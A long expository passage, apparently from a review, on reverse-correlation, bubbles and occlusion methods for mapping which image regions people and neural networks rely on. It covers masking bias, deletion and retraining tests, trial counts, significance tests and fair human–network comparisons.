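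Dividing by the difference between the two signals works after subtracting a constant, but only where the signals differ. Murray and Gold listed several cases where people use locations or moments at which the signals are identical, including vernier landmarks, illusory contours and the moments just before and after a target appears. Division also fails where the difference is small. At 1% of the maximum difference, it makes the random error in the map 100 times larger than at the maximum.

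Gosselin and Schyns compared observers' strategies under Bubbles and added noise in a face task and found roughly similar results. Murray and Gold thought the classification image was wrong because Gosselin and Schyns had pooled the noise across faces. A linear observer sorting many faces into two categories would normally have a template for each face, so the noise must be analyzed separately for each combination of face and response.

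Murray and Gold had also given three reasons why added noise should disturb people less than bubbles. It leaves the whole picture visible. People already cope with internal noise, so a moderate amount of external noise does not create a new kind of task. Most persuasively, in nearly every task that researchers had checked, including the one with the discs, the contrast energy people need rises in a straight line with the power of the noise:

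E = k(N + N₀)

Here E is the energy at threshold, N is the power of the added noise, N₀ represents the observer's internal noise, and k depends on how efficiently the observer uses the picture. A straight line means that k stays the same from almost no noise to heavy noise, as it should if the strategy does not change.

Gosselin and Schyns countered that bubbles are disruptive only if they are too large, and that people often see objects partly hidden behind others. They reported a new experiment with 400 to 700 very small bubbles. The more bubbles there were, the less contrast observers needed in the underlying face, and the energy visible on the screen stayed about constant. They took this as a sign that the observers' strategy stayed constant too.

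Murray and Gold found that interpretation plausible but noted that nobody had derived it. They also pointed out that earlier studies had used about 25 larger bubbles. With hundreds of tiny ones, some part of every feature is nearly always visible, so people have less reason to switch features. Even if bubbles don't change people's strategies in one task, they may in others. Gosselin and Schyns had not discussed whether bubbles changed people's strategies in the disc task.

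Murray and Gold made the stronger case that masking can change an observer's strategy, since one clear example is enough to show it. Gosselin and Schyns were right that the size of the bubbles matters, and both sides agreed that many tiny bubbles would be less disruptive than a few large ones. The risk of changing the strategy is greatest when several features are each sufficient for the task and people normally use only one, as in the fragmented figure.

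Later evidence suggests that faces are less vulnerable. *When less is more* (Royer, Blais and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people processed whole faces and how many bubbles they needed. People who were better with whole faces needed fewer bubbles (r = −0.79, or −0.72 after controlling for general visual and cognitive ability), so the two tasks seem to draw on much the same skill. But people who are good with faces may be good at using every part of them, including parts they normally ignore, so the correlation doesn't show that a bubbles image marks the parts people use in whole faces.

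Practice could also change a person's strategy during a long experiment. Lamontagne, Ledrou-Paquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *How does face recognition improve?* that Bubbles studies had not directly examined how strategies change after very extensive exposure to the same faces. Their study used 12,000 trials with ten faces.

### When a network responds to the cover

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a flatworm that a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, labelled correctly. Blacking out square patches changed the label to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were covered. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

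They then tested 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, from most to least prominent, or from least to most prominent. As more patches disappeared, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predicted label often changed even when they covered the least prominent patches first. With a quarter of the picture black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible.

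Using the average colour, a random colour or random pixels instead of black gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify many completely blurred pictures. A blurred patch can therefore still contain the feature the experimenter meant to remove.

The comparison network was a *vision transformer*, which cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch and its position into a list of numbers called a *token*, and combines information across tokens. Deleting a patch's token removes the patch without putting anything in its place. The transformer usually gave the same label or a related one even after large parts of the picture were removed. It also did better than the ResNet when patches were blacked out instead of deleted, so some of its advantage came from the network and not from deleting tokens.

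Jain and colleagues also measured how much the bias affects LIME, which fits a linear formula to scores for masked pictures. They made LIME maps with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed little more than random maps would. The transformer's maps necessarily agreed perfectly, because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

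### Why deletion tests inherit the fault

Researchers often check an attribution map with a deletion test, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with RISE. They gradually cover the image, starting with the pixels the map ranks as most important, and measure how quickly the network's score falls. A rapid fall counts in the map's favour, but the cover itself can also lower the score.

Suppose a picture has ten patches and a score of 1. Only one patch contains evidence for the class, and losing that evidence lowers the score by 0.2. If the cover has no effect of its own, the average score during the deletion test is 0.81 for a map that ranks this patch first and 0.99 for a map that ranks it last. Now suppose each cover also lowers the score by 0.2, wherever it is placed, until the score reaches 0. The averages become 0.17 and 0.25. Both maps now look excellent, because a lower average counts as better,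 and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.08.

Jain and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They tested the ResNet with its own LIME maps, maps from a network of the same design with different random starting weights, maps from the transformer, and random maps. All four kinds changed the ResNet's labels at about the same rate. When they repeated the test on the transformer by dropping tokens, its own maps changed its labels most often and random maps had little effect.

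A deletion test can also favour a map that contains the same error as the test. If a grey square over the sky makes a network choose "kite" instead of "dog", an occlusion map made with grey squares will mark the sky as important for "dog", and a deletion test with grey squares will confirm it. Testing with a different replacement makes this agreement less likely, but both replacements may still cause the same error.

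Qiu and colleagues proposed giving less weight to masked pictures that look unlike the training pictures, both when making a map and when testing it. They compare the network's internal description of a masked picture with its stored description of each class, and take the closest match as h. The weight is

w = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey)

where h_grey is the value for a completely covered picture and h_original is the value for the intact one. They set w to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it is above 1, then multiply the network's score by w. This does not require a new classifier, but it does require training an extra component and access to the network's internal values. It could also miss the error that Jain and colleagues found. A pattern of black squares that closely matches "crossword puzzle" would have a high h, so it would count as a normal picture.

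### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a different deletion test. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each method of making maps, they:

1. made a map of every training and test picture
2. replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour
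3. trained new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures
4. measured their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Because the new networks are trained on pictures with the same kind of gaps, the replacement colour is no longer outside what they have learned from. Hooker and colleagues got the clearest result when they removed pixels at random. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. With 90% of pixels missing, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall in the usual test therefore did not come from lost information. The remaining pixels are spread across the whole picture, and neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network trained on such pictures can still recognise the object.

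In this stricter test, several common methods ranked pixels no better than chance. Two others did much better. Both make a map for each of many noisy copies of the picture, then combine the maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

However, the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network uses. For example, Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to artificial examples of 16 numbers each, only four of which contained information about the answer. They then removed the numbers, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative numbers.

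The original model depended on the numbers that Hooker and colleagues removed, as the vernier observer depends on the fixed line. Those numbers contained no information about the answer, but all 16 numbers shared a source of noise, and a model can use the uninformative ones to cancel that noise in the others. Hooker and colleagues took the fall in accuracy without retraining to be an error, but it correctly shows what the original model needs. The result with retraining shows where the information is.

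Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 networks for one set of pictures. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours to train a ResNet-50 on four graphics processors. At that rate, 450 networks would occupy the same machine for more than a year. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures because even the 120 networks it needed for its comparison were too many to train on ImageNet.

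The scores also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this by smoothing its own method's maps, and their scores improved to match those of two methods whose maps are naturally smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry maps. The bias may arise because a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing region. A comparison is fairer if the researcher first smooths all the maps by the same amount.

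### Training a network to expect missing parts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, questioned Hooker and colleagues' reasoning. For a given trained network, the score undoubtedly fell because the experimenter replaced part of the input. Training on masked inputs might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different network.

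They gave another reason to worry about inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a language model learns to judge single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter replaces "excellent" with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model's score for the symbol depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. The apparent importance of "excellent" is the difference between its score and the symbol's. A map built from such differences therefore partly reflects accidents of training, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

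One simple check is to train the same network design twice from different starting weights. If the two networks give similar scores to intact inputs but not to masked ones, the masks probably cause much of the difference between their maps.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words or word fragments from text:

- deleting them from the sequence
- replacing them with a mask symbol
- setting the numbers that represent them to zero
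- averaging the model's output over plausible substitutes
- blocking the rest of the model from reading them.

Some of these methods disturbed the models less than others, but training the models on masked text helped much more. For every training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of just 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Because the model had trained on masked text, its response to such text depended less on chance. Unlike Hooker and colleagues' test, this method trains only one network, which the researcher can both use and explain. However, the researcher has to plan for it before training, because a map of a newly trained network may not describe one already in use.

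The same approach worked for images. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half the patches removed at random, its labels became much more stable. In a deletion test, its own LIME maps did better than the other three kinds.

### Correcting the scores after training

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tried to correct the bias without changing the network. Their method, MCal, takes the network's unconverted class scores z for a masked input and computes corrected scores

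z′ = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected answers for masked inputs agree as well as possible with the network's answers for the same inputs when intact. For four classes, this takes only 20 numbers, and the fitting took at most five seconds in their timing experiments. The best results came from fitting a separate correction for each proportion of the input removed.

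They measured the bias by comparing how often the network chooses each class:

bias = Σ q ln(q / p)

Here p is a class's share of the answers for intact inputs, q is its share for masked inputs, and the sum runs over the classes. If two classes split the answers evenly for intact pictures and 78 to 22 for masked ones, the bias is about 0.17.

Sridhar and colleagues tested eight sets of medical images, text and tables. On one set of images, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while using the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. Making a vision transformer ignore the hidden patches reduced it to 0.150, a much smaller improvement than Jain and colleagues' results would suggest. On one set of tables, the correction reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while the model's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213. On brain scans, retraining did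 best, and it usually did better than a single correction for all proportions.

A low value on this measure is necessary but not sufficient to show that masking left the network's behavior unchanged. A network that answered masked pictures at random, in the same proportions as for intact ones, would have a bias of zero. The correction is also meant to reproduce the original answer even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. It can undo a general tendency to answer "healthy" when part of a scan is black, but it can't recover information the network lost because of the black squares.

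There is some direct evidence that the correction improves maps. With the correction, the parts of the brain scans that LIME and a method based on Shapley values ranked highest were better at preserving the original prediction when shown alone. But this test also hides the rest of the scan, so it depends on the correction working.

### Does added noise avoid the problem for networks?

Murray and Gold's three reasons for preferring added noise are based on evidence about people. Added noise leaves the whole picture visible to a network too, but a trained network normally has no internal noise, so even a little external noise may be unlike anything it has processed before. Qiu and colleagues cite work in which a digit classifier made a prediction with 91% confidence for an image of pure Gaussian noise.

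Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared 20 people with eight image classifiers of the time, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, with either white noise or smoother noise that had the coarse and fine structure typical of natural images. They varied the share of signal in the mixture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture, and found the share at which each observer was 50% correct:

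| Observer | White noise | Smoother noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

At these thresholds, people tolerated white noise almost three times as strong as the signal, while the networks tolerated only noise slightly weaker than the signal. People did better with white noise than with smoother noise, but seven of the eight networks did worse. With strong white noise, the networks often answered "hare", "cat" or "couch" whatever the picture showed.

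Noise can also change which parts of a picture a network uses. Jang and colleagues asked people to mark the parts they had relied on, and mapped the important parts for the network VGG-19 by tracing its score back through its layers. When the pictures were nearly clean, the network's maps matched people's marks well. In stronger noise, only a version trained on noisy pictures still matched them reliably. People may misjudge which parts they relied on, but the difference between the two versions suggests that noise disrupted the standard network.

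Murray and Gold's defence therefore doesn't automatically apply to networks. Training on noisy pictures can remove much of the difference. The noise-trained VGG-19 recognised objects in both kinds of noise better than all 20 people and, like them, did better in white noise. The training has to include clean pictures too, because networks trained only on very noisy pictures became worse at recognising clean ones.

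A researcher can check a network by measuring its threshold at several noise levels. For a linear observer without internal noise, N₀ is zero, so doubling the noise power should double the signal energy needed. If doubling the noise power quadruples the energy the network needs, the network is using the signal less efficiently in stronger noise, and a map made in that noise may not apply to cleaner pictures. If the energy needed rises in a straight line with noise power, the result is less conclusive, because the network could have switched between two equally efficient strategies.

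### Checks and remedies

No single way of hiding part of a picture is neutral for every network. The main options differ in cost and in what they leave uncertain:

| Check or remedy | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several replacement colours | One full set of runs per colour | All the colours may create the same misleading edges |
| Filling gaps with a generative model | A second network and much more computing time | The filling may restore the hidden feature or add a new one |
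| Dropping transformer tokens | A small change to the code, and access to the network | It removes only whole patches, and some bias can remain |
| Training with masks or noise | A full training run and often a little accuracy | The map describes the new network |
| Correcting the class scores | Scores for many masked and intact inputs, then seconds of fitting | It corrects overall tendencies, not lost information |
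| Weak multiplicative noise | Many more trials if the observer gives only labels | It shows the effect of small changes, not of absence |
| Predictions about intact pictures | Pictures that differ in the feature of interest | They may also differ in other ways |

The easiest first check is to repeat the masking with several colours. LIME with 1,000 masks and eight colours needs 8,000 runs of the network per picture, which take about two and a half seconds on one graphics card at the speed Jain and colleagues report for a ResNet-50. If the most important regions change with the colour, the researcher should not interpret any one map on its own. Two very different replacements, such as a plain colour and a realistic filling, make a stronger test than two shades of grey.

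Murray and Gold suggested weak multiplicative noise as a gentler mask, but a person may need many more trials with it. The weak noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for on-off masks at half visibility. If other noise causes most of the person's errors, each location affects the responses one-fifth as much, so an equally clear map takes about 25 times as many trials.

A network's graded scores avoid most of this cost, because even a tiny change in them is measurable. For small changes, the result at each pixel is approximately

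pixel's difference from grey × change in score per unit change in the pixel

A researcher with access to the network's weights can calculate this product for every pixel at once, without random trials. But this calculation can't replace occlusion. If a network recognises a bicycle from either wheel, slightly fading one wheel has no effect while the other is visible, so neither wheel would appear on the map.

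The most direct check is to use the map to predict what the observer does with intact pictures. If a bubbles map suggests that a face network relies on the eyes, swapping the eyes between two computer-generated faces should change its answers more often than swapping the mouths. The faces have no holes or grey patches before or after the swap. The experimenter should choose the swaps before seeing the network's answers to them, and include features the map marks as unimportant. If swapping the mouths changes the answers just as often, the map does not describe how the network handles whole faces, even if it passed a deletion test.

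## How many trials are needed and whether a map is real

Random noise never averages out completely, so every experiment produces a map, even if the observer answered at random. A researcher therefore has to work out how many trials a map needs and then test whether its pattern could be due to chance.

### Counting trials for a simple observer

Suppose a linear observer without internal noise views images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of Borji and Lin's digits. The images contain only white noise with a standard deviation of 1. The observer's 784 weights all have the same size, but some are positive and others negative. It gives each of two responses half the time. The map is the average noise for one response minus the average for the other.

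If we rescale the observer's total to a standard deviation of 1, it averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, on trials with one response and −0.80 on trials with the other. Each pixel accounts for 1/√784 of that difference. With 10,000 trials, the size of the expected difference at each pixel and its standard error are

difference = 2 √(2/π) / √784 ≈ 0.057

standard error = √(1/5000 + 1/5000) = 0.02

so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 2.9. That would be convincing for one pixel chosen in advance. But if the observer ignored the noise altogether, about 39 of the 784 pixels would still pass the usual cut-off of 1.96 by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the cut-off to about 4. After 10,000 trials, only about one pixel in eight passes it.

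The number of trials needed for an expected z is

n = (π/2) z² D

where D is the number of pixels. For z = 4 and 784 pixels, this gives about 20,000 trials. Even then, chance variation leaves half the pixels below the cut-off, and getting 80% of them above it takes about 29,000. A person who completes 1,200 to 1,500 trials an hour would need 13 to 17 hours for 20,000, whereas a network needs seconds.

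An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as one of 28 by 28, so reaching the same z takes 64 times as many trials, or about 1.3 million. Correcting for 50,176 tests also raises the cut-off for z to 4.9, which increases the total to 1.9 million. At the speed Jain and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, running these trials takes about ten minutes.

D counts only the pixels the observer uses. If the observer gives equal weight to every pixel in a 7-by-7 patch and ignores the rest, about 1,200 trials are enough to reach z = 4 inside the patch. So if a pilot run finds nothing, the observer may be spreading its weights over many pixels.

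Three other features of an experiment change the count:

- Internal noise multiplies it by 1 + r², where r is the ratio of internal to added noise in the observer's total. If the two are equal, the experiment needs twice as many trials.
- Adding signals that the observer tells apart 75% of the time raises it by about 18%, because the noise then decides fewer of the answers.
- Recording a graded score instead of a label lowers it by about 36%. If the network were exactly linear, 785 different noise fields would be enough to solve for all its weights and a constant.

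*Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* lists published experiments with people that used as few as 390 trials and as many as 20,000. Duwell and Greenberg, in *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, write that an interpretable map usually requires 5,000 to 10,000 trials, and propose reducing that number by matching the noise's mix of coarse and fine detail to the picture's. Adding noise to a blurred face instead of showing noise alone cut the number of trials needed from thousands to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*.

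### What smoothing buys and what it hides

Suppose we divide the 28-by-28 map into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and average each block. If the 16 weights in a block have the same sign, the expected difference stays at 0.057 but the standard error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. Averaging also leaves only 49 tests, so the cut-off falls to about 3.3. The experiment now needs about 830 trials instead of 20,000.

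But if the weights alternate between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, every block averages to zero, and no number of trials will reveal the template. A single important pixel among 15 unused ones is also harder to detect, because averaging divides its effect by 16 but the noise by only 4, which cuts its z to a quarter.

Smoothing, like soft masks, can make random errors look like features. The researcher should therefore choose the amount of smoothing before seeing the map and apply the same smoothing to the chance maps used to test it.

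### Three tests against chance

A permutation test finds the cut-off from the experiment's own data:

1. Shuffle the responses among trials that had the same signal.
2. Recompute the map with the same smoothing, and divide each value by its standard error.
3. Record the largest value anywhere in the map, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

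Any location in the real map beyond this value is significant after correction for the whole map. Taking the maximum is essential because separate cut-offs for each location would mark 5% of unused locations as significant. The test needs no new trials and automatically accounts for smoothing. Xu and colleagues used a permutation test on their face network. *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization* shuffled people's right and wrong answers 1,000 times to test smoothed maps of which levels of detail helped them, and when.

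Random-field theory replaces the shuffling with a formula. Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues adapted it to classification images in 2005. In a smooth map, neighbouring values rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent chances of a false alarm than pixels. For a large two-dimensional map, the chance that noise alone exceeds a high cut-off t somewhere is approximately

P ≈ R · 4 ln 2 · (2π)^(−3/2) · t · e^(−t²/2)

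Here R is the map's area divided by the square of the smoothing filter's width at half its height. Testing for negative values as well doubles P. A 224-by-224 map smoothed with a filter 20 pixels wide has an R of about 125, which gives a cut-off of about 4.1 after adding small terms for the edges, compared with 4.9 for Bonferroni. *An improved theoretical P-value for SPMs based on discrete local maxima* (Worsley, 2005) explains that Bonferroni is accurate when there is little smoothing and random-field theory when there is a lot, and offers a method for intermediate amounts.

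Chauvin and colleagues provided two tests, a pixel test and a cluster test. The pixel test detects high peaks and suits small features. The cluster test detects large connected areas above a lower cut-off and suits broad, weak features. Even when a cluster is significant, some pixels inside it may not be, and the cluster's size depends on the cut-off the researcher chose.

Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, proposed a single number for the whole map, called *infoVal*. They square every pixel's value, add up the squares and take the square root, which gives the map's length L. Consistent choices produce a longer map than random ones. They then simulate 10,000 maps from random choices among the same stimuli and compute

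infoVal = (L − median of simulated lengths) / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median. The constant makes the denominator match a standard deviation when the lengths are normally distributed. Brinkman and colleagues treat values above 1.96 as evidence of signal.

Their code did not match this formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that it left out the constant and added up absolute values instead of squares. They repeated a simulation of 1,000-trial experiments both ways:

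| Share of answers given at random | Maps above 1.96, original code | Maps above 1.96, correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 88% |
| 75% | 55% | 30% |
| 100% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The correct version is stricter than necessary. A researcher who has simulated the random lengths can instead use the 95th percentile of those lengths as the cut-off, which gives a false-positive rate close to 5%.

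A map can have a high infoVal and still be unclear. Our equal-weight observer would reach an infoVal of 1.96 after about 125 trials, when its map correlates only about 0.3 with its template. After 10,000 trials the correlation is 0.94, although few individual pixels pass the corrected test.

A researcher can estimate this correlation without knowing the template by making separate maps from two random halves of the trials. If the two maps correlate at h, the full map of a linear observer correlates with its template at about √(2h / (1 + h)). For the 10,000-trial map, the two half-maps should correlate at about 0.80, which gives 0.94. *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces* used a stricter check, in which people repeated the whole experiment on another day, on average 3.4 days later.

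### Seeing letters in pure noise

A map can pass all these tests even if the pictures never contained what the observer reported. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns showed people unstructured white noise. They firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Reverse correlation produced images of what they had been looking for. Outlines of faces emerged in the same way in a later study by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, described on cogsci.nl. By chance, some noise fields matched a person's idea of a face slightly better than others, and people consistently picked these out.

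These maps are evidence about the observers, which is how Gosselin and Schyns used them, but not evidence that the observers could detect anything in the pictures. The same is true of the digit-like maps that Borji and Lin obtained by feeding a network pure noise. The network had to choose one of ten digits every time, so its answers do not show that it found a digit in any particular image.

The researcher looking at the finished map can make the same mistake as the participants. Brinkman and colleagues warn that independent raters may also find meaning in a map made from random answers. One precaution is to mix the real map with 19 maps made from shuffled responses and ask a colleague who has not seen any of them to pick out the real one. A colleague who guesses will be right one time in 20.

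### When one group makes the images and another rates them

Social psychologists often use reverse correlation in two phases. In the first, people choose between noisy faces, and the researcher averages the faces chosen by everyone in a group into one image. In the second, new participants rate the group images. For example, Bierwiaczonek, Waldzus and van der Zee (2021, *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*) divided 118 international students in Portugal into three groups by how well they had adapted to living there. Each group produced one image of a typical Portuguese face, and three samples of about 50 people rated the images.

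Cone and colleagues (2021) showed that this procedure can produce far too many false positives. The statistical test on the ratings treats the group images as fixed, although different students would have produced different images. Suppose we split 40 people into two groups at random, so there is no real difference between the groups. Their individual images vary in how trustworthy they look, with a standard deviation of 1, and each group image looks as trustworthy as the average of its members' images. One hundred raters then compare the two group images, and their judgements of the difference also have a standard deviation of 1. The test will find a significant difference about 55% of the time. With 400 raters, the rate rises to 76%, because more raters measure the accidental difference more precisely.

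Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have inflated false-positive rates, as Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024) report in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*. The remedy is to have raters judge each participant's image and to treat both participants and raters as sources of variation. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* did this with 527 individual images and used the group images only as illustrations. *How do people perceive listeners?* kept group images, on the grounds that many effects found with them had reappeared in studies using subgroup images. Those studies support the effects they tested but can't show that a new effect is real.

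Individual images are noisier and usually take 300 to 1,000 trials each. Schmitz and colleagues' 2024 method shows 12 or 20 noisy faces per trial instead of two, so at least one is more likely to resemble what the person has in mind. In their two experiments, its images were at least as good as the usual method's.

Treating pixels as independent creates a similar problem. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues compared two group images across 262,143 pixels and reported a correlation of 0.03, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.031. They rightly called the p-values uninformative, but the interval has the same fault. If they used their software's usual noise, which has 4,092 adjustable contrasts, a more realistic interval would include zero.

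Researchers comparing networks can easily repeat the mistake. Suppose they train one network on ordinary photographs and one on noisy photographs, then compare their maps for 50,000 pictures. With so many pictures, almost any difference will be statistically significant, but there is only one network of each kind. To draw a conclusion about the training method, they need several networks trained each way.

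### Repeating the same trials

In the *double-pass* method, an experimenter measures internal noise by showing an observer exactly the same stimuli twice, in a different order, and counting how often the responses agree. The added noise is identical both times, so only internal noise can make the responses differ (*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*).

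For an unbiased linear observer judging noise without a signal, the expected agreement is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(1 / (1 + r²)) / π

with r again the ratio of internal to added noise. Agreement is 100% when r is 0 and two-thirds when r is 1. A visible signal also makes responses agree, so in most experiments the researcher has to fit r and the strength of the signal together, using both agreement and accuracy. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* did this with blocks of 50 trials, in which the last 25 repeated the first 25. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* puts the precision of such estimates at 10% to 20%.

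Double-pass agreement also limits how well any model can predict a person's answers. Neri gives the range for the best possible model, where x is the person's agreement with themselves:

x ≤ best possible match ≤ (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

If a person repeats 75% of their answers, the best possible model matches between 75% and 85% of them. The figure is 85% if the person is equally consistent on every trial, and 75% if they are certain on half the trials and guess on the rest. A network that matches 80% of this person's answers may therefore already be as good as possible.

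A deterministic network gives the same response on 100% of repeated trials. The test is still worth running, because a lower figure may mean that a random component meant only for training is still on. Without such randomness, the network's map can vary only because the experimenter drew different noise or masks, or because training produced a different network. More trials reduce the first kind of variation but not the second.

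### Random masks, training seeds and randomised weights

A researcher can measure how much a map varies with the choice of random masks by remaking it with new masks or by calculating its standard error. Suppose a network's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 4,000 masks, each showing half of a 7-by-7 grid. The estimated effect of showing each cell then has a standard error of about 0.0095. After correction for testing 49 cells, effects smaller than about 0.03 could be due to chance.

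Measuring the variation that comes from training requires more networks, each trained with different random starting weights and a different order of pictures. Five networks are enough to reveal large differences but give only a rough average. The 95% interval for that average extends 1.24 times the standard deviation across the networks in either direction, however many masks the researcher uses for each network.

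Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputing the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels and keeps only positive contributions, changed little when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

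Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the results of the sanity check depend on the task. When the object to be recognised is the only one in the picture, maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising from the output down leaves the early layers' activity intact, so strongly active regions can legitimately remain prominent. They also found that the usual similarity measures favour noisy maps, because noise makes any two maps look different. The check can therefore detect a method that ignores the trained weights, but it is a poor way to rank methods that respond to them.

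Comparing the map with one from a randomised network shows whether training shaped it, which a significance test cannot show. A network with random weights is still deterministic, so its outputs depend consistently on the noise, and its classification image can easily pass a permutation test. Passing shows only that the map reflects that network's responses. The researcher should plot both maps on the same colour scale, because a random network's scores may hardly vary, and stretching its map to the full range would make tiny differences look important.

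Simulated data can test the analysis. rcisignal, a software toolkit for face experiments, can generate responses that are random or that depend on a chosen region, such as the eyes. An analysis should find nothing in the random responses and should identify the chosen region when the responses depend on it. The guide also lists the toolkit's measures that lack independent validation for this kind of data, including infoVal for group averages.

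### What a report should state

A reader can judge whether a map is real if the report gives:

- the number of trials or masks, and how many trials fell under each signal and response
- the type of noise, the amount of smoothing and when the researcher chose it
- the significance test, and whether its cut-off applies to the whole map or to each location separately
- the correlation between maps from two halves of the trials, before and after smoothing
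- double-pass agreement for people, or confirmation that a network gives identical scores to identical inputs
- the number of people or separately trained networks, and how much their individual maps differ
- maps from shuffled responses and from a network with random weights, on the same colour scale as the real one
- the complete map, including the parts that did not reach significance.

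## Comparing what people use with what networks use

Two reliable maps may still not be comparable. A bubbles image from a person naming faces and an occlusion map from a network naming dog breeds differ in the pictures, the task, the difficulty and the method, and any of these differences could change the maps. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, therefore recommend testing people and networks under conditions that are as similar as possible.

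### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and networks should be tested on the same pictures with the same possible answers. Most image networks sort pictures into 1,000 classes, while experimenters usually ask people a simpler question. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used an animal-or-not task and counted a network's answer as "animal" if its most probable class was an animal. Adding up the probabilities of all the animal classes can give a different answer. If a network gives ten breeds of dog 6% each and "carton" 40%, the first method counts its answer as "not animal", while the second counts it as "animal" because the dog breeds add up to 60%.

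The task should also be equally hard for people and networks. Jang and colleagues found that people tolerate much stronger noise than standard networks do, so noise that keeps people at 75% correct could leave a network guessing, and that alone would make the network's map faint. The experimenter can equalise accuracy by choosing a separate noise level for each observer. Because the noise levels then differ, it is also worth comparing maps at a shared level where neither observer is guessing or perfect.

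People who can look for as long as they like move their eyes and check details. Fel and colleagues showed each picture for 400 milliseconds and allowed 550 milliseconds in total for an answer. These limits make the human task more like a network's single pass through its layers, although viewing time has no exact equivalent in a network.

Maps for people and networks should come from the same method. Many studies compare the places people click on with a network's gradients, but these two methods could give different maps even for a single observer, as they do for the four-pixel vernier observer. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same masks for people and vision-language models. The masks hid about a third of each of 200 pictures, in three different positions. Sixty people and the models described the masked pictures, and the study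 measured how much their descriptions differed from descriptions of the intact pictures. With only three mask positions, the resulting maps are coarse.

Finally, people do not agree perfectly with one another, which limits how well any network can match them. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, calculate the limit as

ceiling = √(people's reliability × network's reliability)

A deterministic network has a reliability of 1, so the ceiling is √(2h / (1 + h)), where h is the correlation between people's results from the two halves. The same formula applies to maps from two halves of the trials. If h is 0.67, the ceiling is about 0.9.

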